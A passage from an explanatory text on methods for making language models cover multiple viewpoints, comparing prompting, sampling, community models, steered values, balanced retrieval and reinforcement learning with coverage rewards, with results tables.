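| Tenants need protection, but so does construction | Some residents | Limit yearly increases in older buildings only |
| Taxpayers, not landlords, should bear the cost | Other residents | Help poorer households pay |

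Four short paragraphs would follow, one for each row. The developer can check the list, but its contents still come from the model.

### How many views a model can list

Hayati and colleagues also tested how many distinct opinions a model can produce. They asked GPT-4 for one opinion on a statement and then for more, a few at a time, up to 20. GPT-4 grouped the criteria behind these opinions by similar meaning, and the researchers counted the groups. For claims from the Reddit debate forum Change My View, the median was seven groups on each side. For the narrower question of whether a text is hate speech, it was four groups on one side and five on the other.

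These figures probably overstate the number of viewpoints, because one opinion usually contains several criteria. Against the statement "It's good to be a hard worker", GPT-4 objected that hard work causes burnout, that it takes time from family and leisure, and that it disturbs peace of mind. These three opinions contain nine criteria, but they are all versions of the objection that work crowds out the rest of life. A person who responded to the same statement also mentioned burnout, but added that working smart can be more effective and that the value of hard work depends on the context.

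The researchers paid crowd workers to write opinions on the same statements. The workers' opinions against the forum claims contained 11 groups of criteria on average, and GPT-4's contained 8.3. One person usually produced fewer than GPT-4, but two people together tended to match or exceed it. When people disagreed with a social norm, their most common criterion was personal growth, while the models favoured freedom and autonomy. The researchers did not compare the models' lists with a survey, so the study measures how much a model can generate but does not establish who holds those opinions.

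### Sampling many answers and merging them

Language models generate text partly at random, so a developer can also ask the same question many times, delete the duplicates, and have a model merge what remains. If a view appears in a share *p* of the model's responses, the chance that *n* independent responses include it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model mentions rent subsidies in 2% of its responses, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of fifty responses will mention them. If it mentions them in only 0.2%, the chance falls to about 10%, and the developer has paid for many repetitive responses.

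In practice, language models often give repetitive responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. More random settings reduced the repetition only slightly. Using another company's model may not help much either, since the average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 responses compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

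The similarity score partly reflects a shared topic. Answers for and against rent control would both mention tenants, landlords and rents, so they could score as similar even though they disagree. *The One-Word Census* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether one-word answers match exactly, and still finds that 105 models converge. *NoveltyBench* (2025) also reports a lack of diversity in all twenty models it tested. None of these studies focuses on political disputes, where models may have learned a standard list of positions.

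Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking a model for many answers in a single response works better than asking for one answer many times. This is probably because the model can read its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. To remove duplicates, the researchers went through the answers in order and kept each one only if a classifier judged it different from all those already kept. The classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time in one test and 88% in another, so it misses some duplicates and removes some distinct answers.

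They scored a set *A* of *B* answers to a question *q* by adding up the quality of the distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total:

$$\text{Diversity coverage}(q,A)=\frac{\sum_{a\in \text{uniq}(q,A)}\text{quality}(q,a)}{\text{highest possible total for } B \text{ answers}}.$$

The best of 18 models scored 23.8% on a set of real user requests when each model gave 50 answers per request. That model was one of the smallest, and about 43 of its 50 answers were distinct, but their quality was below average. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models did not raise the score. Choosing the best model for each request would have raised it to 33.0%, but a program trained to predict that model reached only 26.3%. The requests were for things like jokes and memory aids, so these figures may not apply to contested questions.

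Another prompting method, verbalized sampling, has the model give several responses and a probability for each. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes it as a leading prompt-based way to increase variety. Developers shouldn't present these probabilities to readers as levels of public support, because they are the model's estimates of how likely each response is, not poll results.

Views can also disappear when a model merges them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) isolates this step by starting from opinions that people wrote. On each of ten public questions, 300 Americans gave their opinion, and 18 models summarised the replies. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions in the input affected the result. The scores came from a small judging model trained on people's ratings. Its correlation with human judgments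 was about 0.48, which is too low to trust its score for a single summary but well ahead of the next-best judge, at about 0.20. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) raises the concern that such summaries could be unfair when officials use them to make policy. A developer can shuffle the inputs and merge them several times, which should reduce the effect of order but won't restore a view that every version omits.

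### Modular Pluralism: a model for each community

Sampling one model repeatedly draws on a single set of habits. The 2024 system Modular Pluralism instead gathers comments from small models that have each learned from a different community's writing. Its designers took six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained them further on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts, using news for three of the copies and social media for the other three. Given a question *q*, each community model *cᵢ* writes a comment *mᵢ*, and the main model reads them all and writes the answer:

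$$m_i = c_i(q), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{LLM}(q \mid m_1,\ldots,m_6).$$

The main model's weights don't change. It is instructed to comment on the situation using the passages. If a community is missing, a developer can train another small model on that community's texts and add it.

*Modular Pluralism* reports that the system increased coverage of listed values by an average of 68.5%, a relative gain from a low base. With the six standard community models, the answers covered 15% of the listed values when Llama 2 13B was the main model and 29% when it was ChatGPT. Adding models trained on cultural texts from different continents raised these figures to 25% and 38%. Human judges also preferred the system's answers to prompted ones when asked which better reflected pluralistic values.

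The paper describes main models as generally faithful to the comments, but its figures suggest that many comments are lost in the merge. On average, only 51.2% of the comments supported at least one sentence in the final answer. The rate was higher for comments from the social media models (57.7%) than for those from the news models (44.7%), while political leaning made no significant difference. About a third of the sentences in the answers had no basis in any comment, so the main model had added them. These additions can fill gaps, but they also bring back the main model's own range of views, which the community models were supposed to broaden.

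A model trained on partisan news can also misrepresent the people who read that news, because it learns what outlets publish, which may be angrier or more uniform than what their readers think. The designers warn that a badly chosen pool of models could reinforce stereotypes, and that a hateful group could have its own model added.

### Roles written for each medical case

Fixed community models suit questions about national politics better than questions about health. On a health benchmark called VITAL, Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the main model alone for six of the seven main models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed pool with roles written for each case. Its system, EthosAgents, prompts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write six roles, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an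 emotion and a stake in the case. One is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and has a duty to reduce harm to the population. Another model writes a comment in each role, and the main model merges the six comments.

Prompting one model to write from several roles needs no extra training, and the roles can fit the case. For a question about removing a tumour, they could be the patient, the surgeon and a relative, none of whom corresponds to a newspaper's political leaning. But the choice of views again depends on a single model, which may produce the characters most common in the fiction and ethics textbooks it was trained on.

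### VISPA: steering towards selected values

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, start from values instead of characters. They compiled a list of 31, including benevolence, tradition, utilitarianism, honour and karma. For each question, a small classifier scores how relevant each value is, and the system keeps the top six.

A helper model then writes one comment for each selected value. The system pushes it towards the value by changing its internal activity while it writes, a technique called activation steering. The researchers first compare the model's activity on pairs of texts that differ only in whether they support the value, which gives a direction *v* for that value. During writing, the system adds a multiple of this direction to the activity *h* in certain layers:

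$$\hat{h}_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \lambda_V\, v_{V,\ell},$$

where *ℓ* is the layer, *V* is the value and *λ* is the strength of the push. The standard version sets *λ* for each input, aiming for the smallest push that brings out the value. Since pushing towards several values at once gives unstable text, the system steers each comment separately, and the main model merges them at the end. The helper must be an open model, but the main model can be a closed one.

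The table shows the share of listed values that each method covered on VITAL, measured with the entailment scoring described earlier.

| Main model | No assistance | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
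| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| Average | 26.9% | 20.3% | 29.9% | 36.4% |

VISPA beat the unassisted model every time, but EthosAgents did worse than the unassisted model with Gemma and ChatGPT. EthosAgents did best with the two Qwen models. Outside healthcare, on the data originally used for Modular Pluralism and with Llama 2 13B as the main model, VISPA (30.3%) and EthosAgents (30.0%) scored almost the same, and both beat Modular Pluralism (22.2%). The choice of main model can matter as much as the method, because an unassisted Gemma 7B covered more values than VISPA did with any of the other six main models.

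Automatic value selection explains little of VISPA's gain. Zheng and colleagues reran six of the main models with either six random values or a fixed set of ten. Average coverage was 34.7% with random values, 36.3% with the fixed ten and 36.7% with automatic selection. The researchers conclude that relevance matters, but these small differences suggest that most of the benefit comes from writing separate steered comments. Selection does save work, since six selected comments cover about as much as the fixed ten.

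The list of values also limits what an answer can include. In one test case, someone considers destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The benchmark lists protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The answer might still mention pollution or the rig's owner, but none of the six values specifically covers either.

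Two volunteers from outside the project compared answers to 100 cases. They judged VISPA more pluralistic than EthosAgents in 55, less so in 15 and equal in 30. The researchers attribute this to EthosAgents' tendency to list ethical frameworks side by side. In a case about removing a tumour, EthosAgents' answer went through the frameworks, while VISPA's discussed informed consent and the risks of the operation. A patient would probably learn more from VISPA's answer, even if both mention the same number of values.

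### Balancing the documents a model reads

Many chatbots search the web or a document collection before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model bases its answer on the top few results, so the mix of sources can determine which views the answer includes. Suppose a landlords' association publishes thirty accurate articles on the drawbacks of rent control. If they fill the top search results, a model could summarise them faithfully, cite every claim correctly, and still leave out the tenants' case.

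In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 210 controversial questions on 42 topics. They added one-sided documents to a collection and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer from the top five results. Another model labelled each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels to get a stance score. When the added documents made up 6.4% of the debate material on a topic, the score was +0.12 if they argued for the proposal and −0.13 if they argued against it. At 18.9%, the scores were +0.37 and −0.33. Two annotators checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found that the sources supported the claims in all 252, so fact-checking would not have caught the problem.

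Their remedy sits between the search and the model:

1. The search returns 50 documents, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as for, against or neutral.
2. The system selects the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document. If a category is short, it looks further down the list, and if it still can't fill the five places, it uses the highest-ranked documents left.
3. An added instruction warns the model that its sources may be unbalanced and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally.

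At the highest level of added documents, the stance scores fell to +0.02 and +0.02. The quota did most of the work.

| What the system changed | Added documents argue for | Added documents argue against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Instruction only | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Quota only | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Quota and instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

An instruction can't supply arguments missing from the sources. Selecting documents for varied content isn't enough either, because five documents can contain five different arguments for the same side. With a standard method for choosing varied documents, the score in the "against" collection was still −0.15, although the method selected slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did.

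A score near zero doesn't prove that each answer is balanced, since one-sided answers in opposite directions can also average zero. Ratings of individual answers are more reassuring. On the original collection, with no added documents, GPT-5.4 rated the coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the full method and 4.0 without it. Two people who compared 50 pairs of answers also rated the full method higher.

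The quota has only three categories, so it can miss some positions. In the rent control example, a document that favours limits only in older buildings could count as "for" or "neutral", and the system wouldn't look for a separate document on rent subsidies. The quota also depends on the classifier, which put at least one selected document in the wrong category for 23% to 30% of the questions. And if a developer applied the quota to the cause of global warming, the system would look for two documents that deny the human role. The researchers used the quota only on questions where evidence supports more than one position, and a working system would need a way to recognise such questions.

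### Cost, control and what the merge loses

The methods differ most in who ends up choosing the views.

| Method | Work for each answer | What determines the views | Main way to lose or distort a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction | One response | The model's habits | The answer settles into two sides |
| Two-sided template | Two one-sided cases and a merge | The developer, who names the sides | Third positions have no place |
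| Repeated sampling | Dozens of responses and a merge | The model's habits | Rare views never come up |
| Community models | Six short comments and a merge | The texts chosen for training | About half the comments leave no trace |
| Roles for each case | Six roles, six comments and a merge | The model that writes the roles | People become stock characters |
| Steered values | 31 relevance scores, six comments and a merge | The list of values and a classifier | Concerns outside the list get no comment |
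| Stance quota | One response and a quick classification | The document collection and the quota | Positions between "for" and "against" blur |

The stance quota needs the least computation of the more elaborate methods. Classifying 20 documents took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the time Claude needed to write the answer. On an ordinary processor, it took about 16% of that time. *Modular Pluralism* argues that six small models add little computation to a main model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* says that running several models for each answer adds complexity and delay, and trains a single model instead.

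Every method that merges comments would benefit from checking the final answer for missing views, which none of the reported experiments does. The system still has the separate comments when the main model finishes, so it could test whether each one is reflected in the answer and request a revision if a distinct view was left out. This would require another round of computing and make some answers longer. It also wouldn't detect caricature, because a comment that misrepresents tenants would pass the check as long as the answer reflected it.

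Retrieval has an advantage because the views can come from documents that tenants or landlords wrote themselves. A reader can follow the citation and check whether the tenants' union made that argument. With a generated role or a steered comment, the only source is a model's prediction of what a tenant or landlord would say.

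## Training a model to cover viewpoints without being asked

A prompt or a multi-model system must be applied to each answer. A developer can instead train a model to cover the main views without being instructed to. Ordinary training unintentionally has some of this effect.

### What ordinary training does

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett compared two small, 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. The raw version had only learned to predict text, while the chat version had also gone through instruction training and preference training. Each version answered 434 short questions on disputed topics five times, and GPT-4 labelled every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

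The raw model answered yes or no most of the time. The chat model answered "both" much more often, and its five answers to the same question agreed with each other more. The average overlap in vocabulary between those answers, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and their average length rose from 37 to 412 words. The chat model therefore showed more Overton pluralism but less distributional pluralism. For example, someone who asked the raw model about rent control five times might have got three short answers in favour and two against, while the chat model would have given much the same two-sided essay each time.

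Lake and colleagues then checked whether the training had removed anything useful. For a second set of 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged how much of the raw model's answer also appeared in the chat model's answer, and separately rated how helpful the raw answer was. Raw answers with a lot of material missing from the chat answers were mostly unhelpful. The researchers could also get the raw model to imitate the chat model closely by giving it sample answers and a summary of the answer they wanted. Both results suggest that the training mostly selected and combined material the raw model could already write. The comparison can't reveal a viewpoint the raw model never learned, because it would be missing from both models' answers.

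"Both" is not always a good answer. One of the 434 questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and a two-sided answer to it would be false balance. The label also doesn't show whether an answer covers a third or fourth view.

Later measurements show that a newer model's default answer can leave out many viewpoints. The eight models on OvertonBench covered about two in five viewpoints on average. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to analyse a topic in one paragraph. Its answers scored 21.0 out of 100 on a test of how well they reflected a list of viewpoints. Asking for multiple perspectives, without the one-paragraph limit, raised the score only to 27.3. Ordinary training thus teaches models to write answers that look multi-perspective but omit many perspectives.

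### A list of viewpoints to train on

Fu and colleagues trained models to fill these gaps with a method they call OP-GRPO. The method requires a list of viewpoints for every question, so that a program can check which ones a response left out. They took their lists from ValuePrism, a dataset introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues started with 31,000 short situations that people had typed into Delphi, an online demonstration of a model that makes moral judgements. They then used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation and explain how. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty counts against the lie, while the friend's wellbeing counts in favour of it. The dataset has 218,000 such entries, about seven per situation.

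Fu and colleagues rewrote each entry as a sentence that names a perspective and then explains it. As noted earlier, more than half of the situations contained at least one redundant perspective. The researchers cleaned the data in three steps:

1. A small, fast program compared the sentences within each situation and flagged pairs with similar meanings.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, judged each flagged pair three times. If it called the pair redundant at least twice, the researchers deleted one of the two sentences. On 100 pairs that people had labelled, this model was right 90.5% of the time.
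3. The researchers dropped the 247 situations that had only one or two perspectives left. For the 3,284 with three or four, Qwen3-14B wrote new ones to bring the total to five, and people reviewed and lightly edited them.

The cleaned dataset has 30,781 situations, each with at least five reference viewpoints. The share of situations without redundancy rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

### Teaching the format

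The smaller models first learned to imitate example responses, which Qwen3-14B wrote from the reference viewpoints for 16,000 situations. Each response has two blocks. The first lists the viewpoints, one sentence each, in the same wording pattern as the references. The second is a prose summary meant for the reader. For rent control, the first block might include "In the perspective of housing security, tenants need protection from sudden increases", and the summary would include the same point in a paragraph.

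The list in the first block is there for the scoring program, which can compare one sentence with another much more reliably than it can find five viewpoints in free-flowing prose. The model would learn the wrong things from unreliable scores. Readers benefit only if improvements in the list carry over to the summary. This happened in one of the smaller models, whose summaries reflected more of the reference viewpoints as training went on.

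### Matching generated views to reference views

To score a response, the program has to detect when two differently worded sentences express the same view. It uses a sentence-embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares two lists to get a similarity score, with a maximum of 1.

A general-purpose embedding model can easily score different viewpoints on rent control as similar, because every sentence on the topic mentions rents and tenants. Fu and colleagues therefore trained theirs further on 15,328 triplets, each containing a viewpoint, a second sentence that repeats it, and a third that makes a different point about the same situation. The training moves the embeddings of the first two closer together and the embedding of the third further away. Before comparing sentences, the program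 also replaces frequent words from the question with placeholders.

The simplest way to match would be to pair each generated sentence with the reference it most resembles. But suppose the references include "tenants need protection from sudden increases" and "limit increases in older buildings only". The model writes two sentences:

| Generated sentence | Similarity to "tenants need protection" | Similarity to "older buildings only" |
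|---|---|---|
| Families should not have to move because of a sudden increase | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Protect tenants in older buildings, but leave new ones alone | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Both generated sentences are closest to the first reference, so the simple method would report the second reference as missing. OP-GRPO instead uses each reference and each generated sentence in at most one pair. It finds the highest score in the table (0.91), pairs those two sentences and removes both from the table. It then repeats this with the highest remaining score until no score above 0.70 is left. The second generated sentence now matches the second reference at 0.78, so both references count as covered.

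The researchers tested the matcher on reference sentences they had paraphrased by hand, and counted it as correct only if it matched every sentence in a set. The tuned model with one-to-one matching succeeded 94.4% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the untuned model with simple matching. The best language model they tried as a judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 81.6% and took about sixteen times as long. The 94.4% is probably optimistic, since the researchers chose the threshold that did best on this same test. A paraphrase is also easier to recognise than a view a model has phrased independently. One-to-one matching can also err when the model repeats itself, because the leftover sentence may be just similar enough to another reference to earn credit for a view it doesn't express.

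### The reward

Each response earns a single number, made up of three parts. The coverage part uses the share of reference viewpoints that found a match, and the uniqueness part uses the share of generated viewpoints that are distinct:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{matched reference viewpoints}}{\text{all reference viewpoints}}, \qquad r_{\text{uniq}} = \frac{\text{distinct groups of generated viewpoints}}{\text{all generated viewpoints}}.$$

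For uniqueness, the program merges generated sentences with nearly the same meaning and counts the groups that remain. The third part, *R_fmt*, is worth up to 0.2. It rewards a response for using the two blocks correctly, following the sentence pattern, and mentioning the named perspectives again in the summary. Near-duplicate lines cost 0.2, though this part can't fall below zero. In its simple form, the total is

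$$R = 1.5\,r_{\text{cov}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

Suppose a question has five reference viewpoints. A response lists six views, three of which match a reference, and two of the six say the same thing, which leaves five distinct groups. The format is perfect. The reward is then

$$R = 1.5 \times \tfrac{3}{5} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.2 = 0.9 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.35.$$

The actual training used steps instead of this smooth formula, so that tiny differences in similarity would not change the reward.

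| Share of references matched | Coverage reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Under 20% | 0.3 |
| 20% to under 40% | 0.6 |
| 40% to under 60% | 0.9 |
| 60% to under 80% | 1.2 |
| 80% or more | 1.5 |

The uniqueness score is 0.3 if every view is distinct, 0.2 if more than 80% are, 0.1 if more than 60% are, and 0 otherwise. The same response therefore scored 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6 in training.

Because the reward rises in steps, a response that matches four of five references already earns the full 1.5, and matching the fifth adds nothing. With ten references, a response can miss two and still earn the full reward. Overton pluralism requires every reasonable view, but this reward stops increasing once a response covers four-fifths of them. The views most likely to be missing are those hardest for the model to produce.

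The reward also does not penalize views that nobody holds. In the simple formula, adding a distinct but absurd seventh view would raise the uniqueness share from 5/6 to 6/7 and the total from 1.35 to about 1.36. A measure of validity is meant to prevent this.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The last step is to turn rewards into changes in the model's weights. A reward of 1.6 means little by itself, because some questions are easier to cover than others. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind the second half of OP-GRPO's name, handles this by having the model write several responses to the same question and comparing them with each other. If response *i* earns the reward *R_i*, its advantage is

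$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_K)},$$

where *K* is the number of responses in the group and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose four responses about rent control receive rewards of 1.6, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0. Their mean is 1.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.21, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes each word of the first response a little more likely in that context and each word of the last a little less likely. The two average responses have almost no effect. The method doesn't identify which sentence raised the reward, but over thousands of questions, whatever the better responses have in common, such as an extra viewpoint, becomes more frequent.

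Large changes based on a handful of responses could ruin the model, so GRPO limits them. For each word *t*, let *ρ_t* be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The training increases the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the stated limits. If *ε* is 0.2, for example, the model gains nothing by making a word in a good response more than 20% likelier in one round. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts away from a fixed reference copy, which helps it keep its other abilities.

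Fu and colleagues ran this stage on 12,000 situations. They call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the human contribution is in the reference viewpoints, and no person rates the responses during training.

### Results

The main test used 2,000 situations from the cleaned dataset. An entailment model estimated the probability that each response implied the reference viewpoints, and the table gives the average as a percentage. The last column gives scores on the OvertonBench questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained models and GPT-5.4 were prompted to give multiple perspectives, while the trained models were prompted only for a "structured comprehensive analysis" and opinions on the topic.

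| Model | Reference viewpoints | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 24.1 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 43.9 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
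| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

All four trained models, even the one with 1.5 billion parameters, scored higher on the reference viewpoints than GPT-5.4 and the six-community system from *Modular Pluralism*. The trained models also did better than their prompted versions on questions translated into Chinese. The trained models' scores varied little between a friendly request, a request for pros and cons, and a short instruction.

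The prompt may have put the untrained models at a disadvantage, though. It suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, whereas the references are mostly values, rights and duties. A model that followed the suggestion would devote part of its answer to history and technology, which seldom appear in the references. Asking for the relevant values, rights and duties would have made the comparison fairer.

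The scores also depend on the choice of entailment model. Fu and colleagues repeated part of the test with two other entailment models. On situations with five references, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6, 43.1 and 71.6 under the three entailment models, beating its prompted version each time. But on situations with ten references, Modular Pluralism scored 26.0 under one of the alternatives and beat two of the three trained models in the test. The advantage of training over prompting is therefore robust, but its advantage over Modular Pluralism depends partly on the entailment model.

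### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-3B with parts of the scoring removed. The table shows the entailment score on situations with five and with ten reference viewpoints.

| Similarity model | Matching | Five references | Ten references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | One-to-one | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Untuned | One-to-one | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Tuned | Simple | 39.4 | 29.8 |
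| Untuned | Simple | 30.1 | 25.2 |

One-to-one matching helped more than tuning the similarity model, and removing either one from the full method lowered the score by at least six points. Without both, the reinforcement learning reward measured coverage poorly, and the trained model scored lower on five references (30.1) than the untrained model did with the multi-perspective prompt (33.2).

They also varied the weight on coverage relative to uniqueness. The last two columns show how distinct the generated views were, as a percentage.

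| Coverage : uniqueness | Entailment, five references | Entailment, ten | Distinctness, five | Distinctness, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| 5 : 1 | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

A small weight on uniqueness removed most of the repetition without lowering coverage. Without that weight, responses grew steadily longer during training. A larger weight lowered coverage by several points and raised distinctness by about one point, which makes sense because the easiest way to avoid repetition is to offer fewer views.

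### Why the order changes on OvertonBench

The trained Qwen3-8B beats GPT-5.4 by 8 points on the reference viewpoints, but the two are practically tied on the OvertonBench questions. GPT-5.4 scores 0.441 there and Qwen3-8B scores 0.428, a difference of less than one fully covered question out of 60. The contrast is clearer for the smallest trained model, which beats GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points on the references but scores 0.342 on OvertonBench, about 0.1 behind.

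The models probably learned a general habit of including more views, which carries over to new questions, and the style of the reference lists, which helps only on the test built from those lists. All four trained models improved on OvertonBench, where Qwen3-8B's score rose by about 27%. On the test built from the reference lists, its score rose by 73%. In one published response about playing video games when there is no work to do, a trained model lists ten perspectives, including a "right to leisure", a "right to privacy", a "duty to self-care" and a "duty to contribute". These headings come from ValuePrism's scheme. An entailment model will easily detect these perspectives in a response that uses the same terms, but few people would state their opinion on video games that way.

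The two tests can rank models very differently. When prompted, Llama 3.2 3B has the lowest reference score in the table, but on OvertonBench it beats the trained Qwen2.5 models.

The OvertonBench figures also have weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how well each new response would represent the original study's participants, based on opinions they had written for that study, but the participants never read the new responses. Fu and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions, from judging whether the whole response represents a person to judging whether at least one clear perspective in it matches the person's opinion. This suits multi-perspective answers better, but it means the 0.428 can't be compared with the published OvertonScores. Even under the more generous rule, the best trained model left out more than half of the viewpoints.

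### When a model writes the viewpoints and people check them

Wu and Bodhwani classify OP-GRPO as Overton pluralism with "human-supported perspectives" as its reference. GPT-4 wrote the original entries, and people later checked a tenth of the dataset. All three annotators approved 91% of the entries in that sample. In a separate study, 613 Americans of varied backgrounds said whether they agreed with entries for 100 situations. Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups, but they note that all the participants lived in the United States and that GPT-4's lists may favour the values of majority groups.

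Such checks catch bad entries well but are poor at finding missing ones. The annotators could also suggest values, rights or duties that GPT-4 had overlooked, but they did so only 0.35% of the time. This may mean that the lists are nearly complete, or that people struggle to think of an eighth consideration after reading seven sensible ones. The second explanation fits the study of criteria described earlier, in which crowd workers wrote their own opinions on forum claims and together raised more groups of considerations than GPT-4 did.

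Wu and Bodhwani observe that people can't select a viewpoint that isn't on the list of candidates, and that no training method can recover it afterwards. If GPT-4 doesn't list rent subsidies, for example, a response that mentions them earns no credit for coverage. A high score on the reference lists therefore means a model produces roughly the considerations GPT-4 would have listed, plus some that Qwen3-14B added.

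Many of the entries also aren't viewpoints in the sense used here, which requires a position, reasons and a group of people who hold it. "Right to privacy", for example, is a consideration. Another published response from the trained model, about stealing money from a corrupt government to return it to the people it robbed, includes the concern that the theft might invade officials' privacy. An annotator could fairly mark that concern as relevant, but it would be hard to find someone who objects to the theft mainly for that reason. The response gives privacy about as much space as the rule of law.

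Better references would start from the views people express. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed each viewpoint and who validated it, and looking for views that models tend to omit. This would be expensive for 30,000 situations, but a developer could collect lists of viewpoints from people for a few hundred prominent disputes and use them at least to choose between differently trained models.

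### Training on answers that people wrote

*Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small amount of human writing can help train a model to give neutral answers. At Google, four writers of different genders, races, religions and countries of residence wrote 300 answers to questions on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States. They based the good answers on Wikipedia's neutrality policy and criticised each other's drafts, usually for one to three rounds. They also wrote biased answers as examples of what to avoid. At least three people scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as neutral.

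The researchers first trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, to imitate the 132 best answers. They then fitted a reward model to all 300 scores and used it for reinforcement learning. In both stages they adjusted only a small set of added weights. The table shows results on 30 topics outside the training data, with no instruction in the prompt to be neutral. Another Google model, Gemini 1.5, labelled the answers.

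| Training | Neutral | Gives supporting details | Oversimplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 55% | 27% |
| Imitating good answers | 90% | 61% | 32% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94% | 73% | 12% |

Most of the gain in neutrality came from imitating 132 good answers, while reinforcement learning mainly improved the detail. The benefit carried over fully to the new topics. When the researchers retrained all the model's weights instead, the answers gave supporting details 77% of the time on familiar topics but only 61% on new ones.

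However, the scores measure neutrality, and an answer needs only two sides to pass. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately preferred short answers to exhaustive ones and did not specify where the perspectives should come from. In their sample answers on gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, the answer from the model trained only by imitation explains that opponents fear minority groups will lose representation. The answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning adds a court ruling and a count of state laws but gives a thinner account of the disagreement, reducing the opponents' case to the claim that the practice is "a form of voter suppression".

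Training on neutrality scores may also lead a model to give both sides to a user who asked for only one. The test questions include requests such as "Can you give me some argument against [topic]?", but the score doesn't depend on how the user phrased the question.

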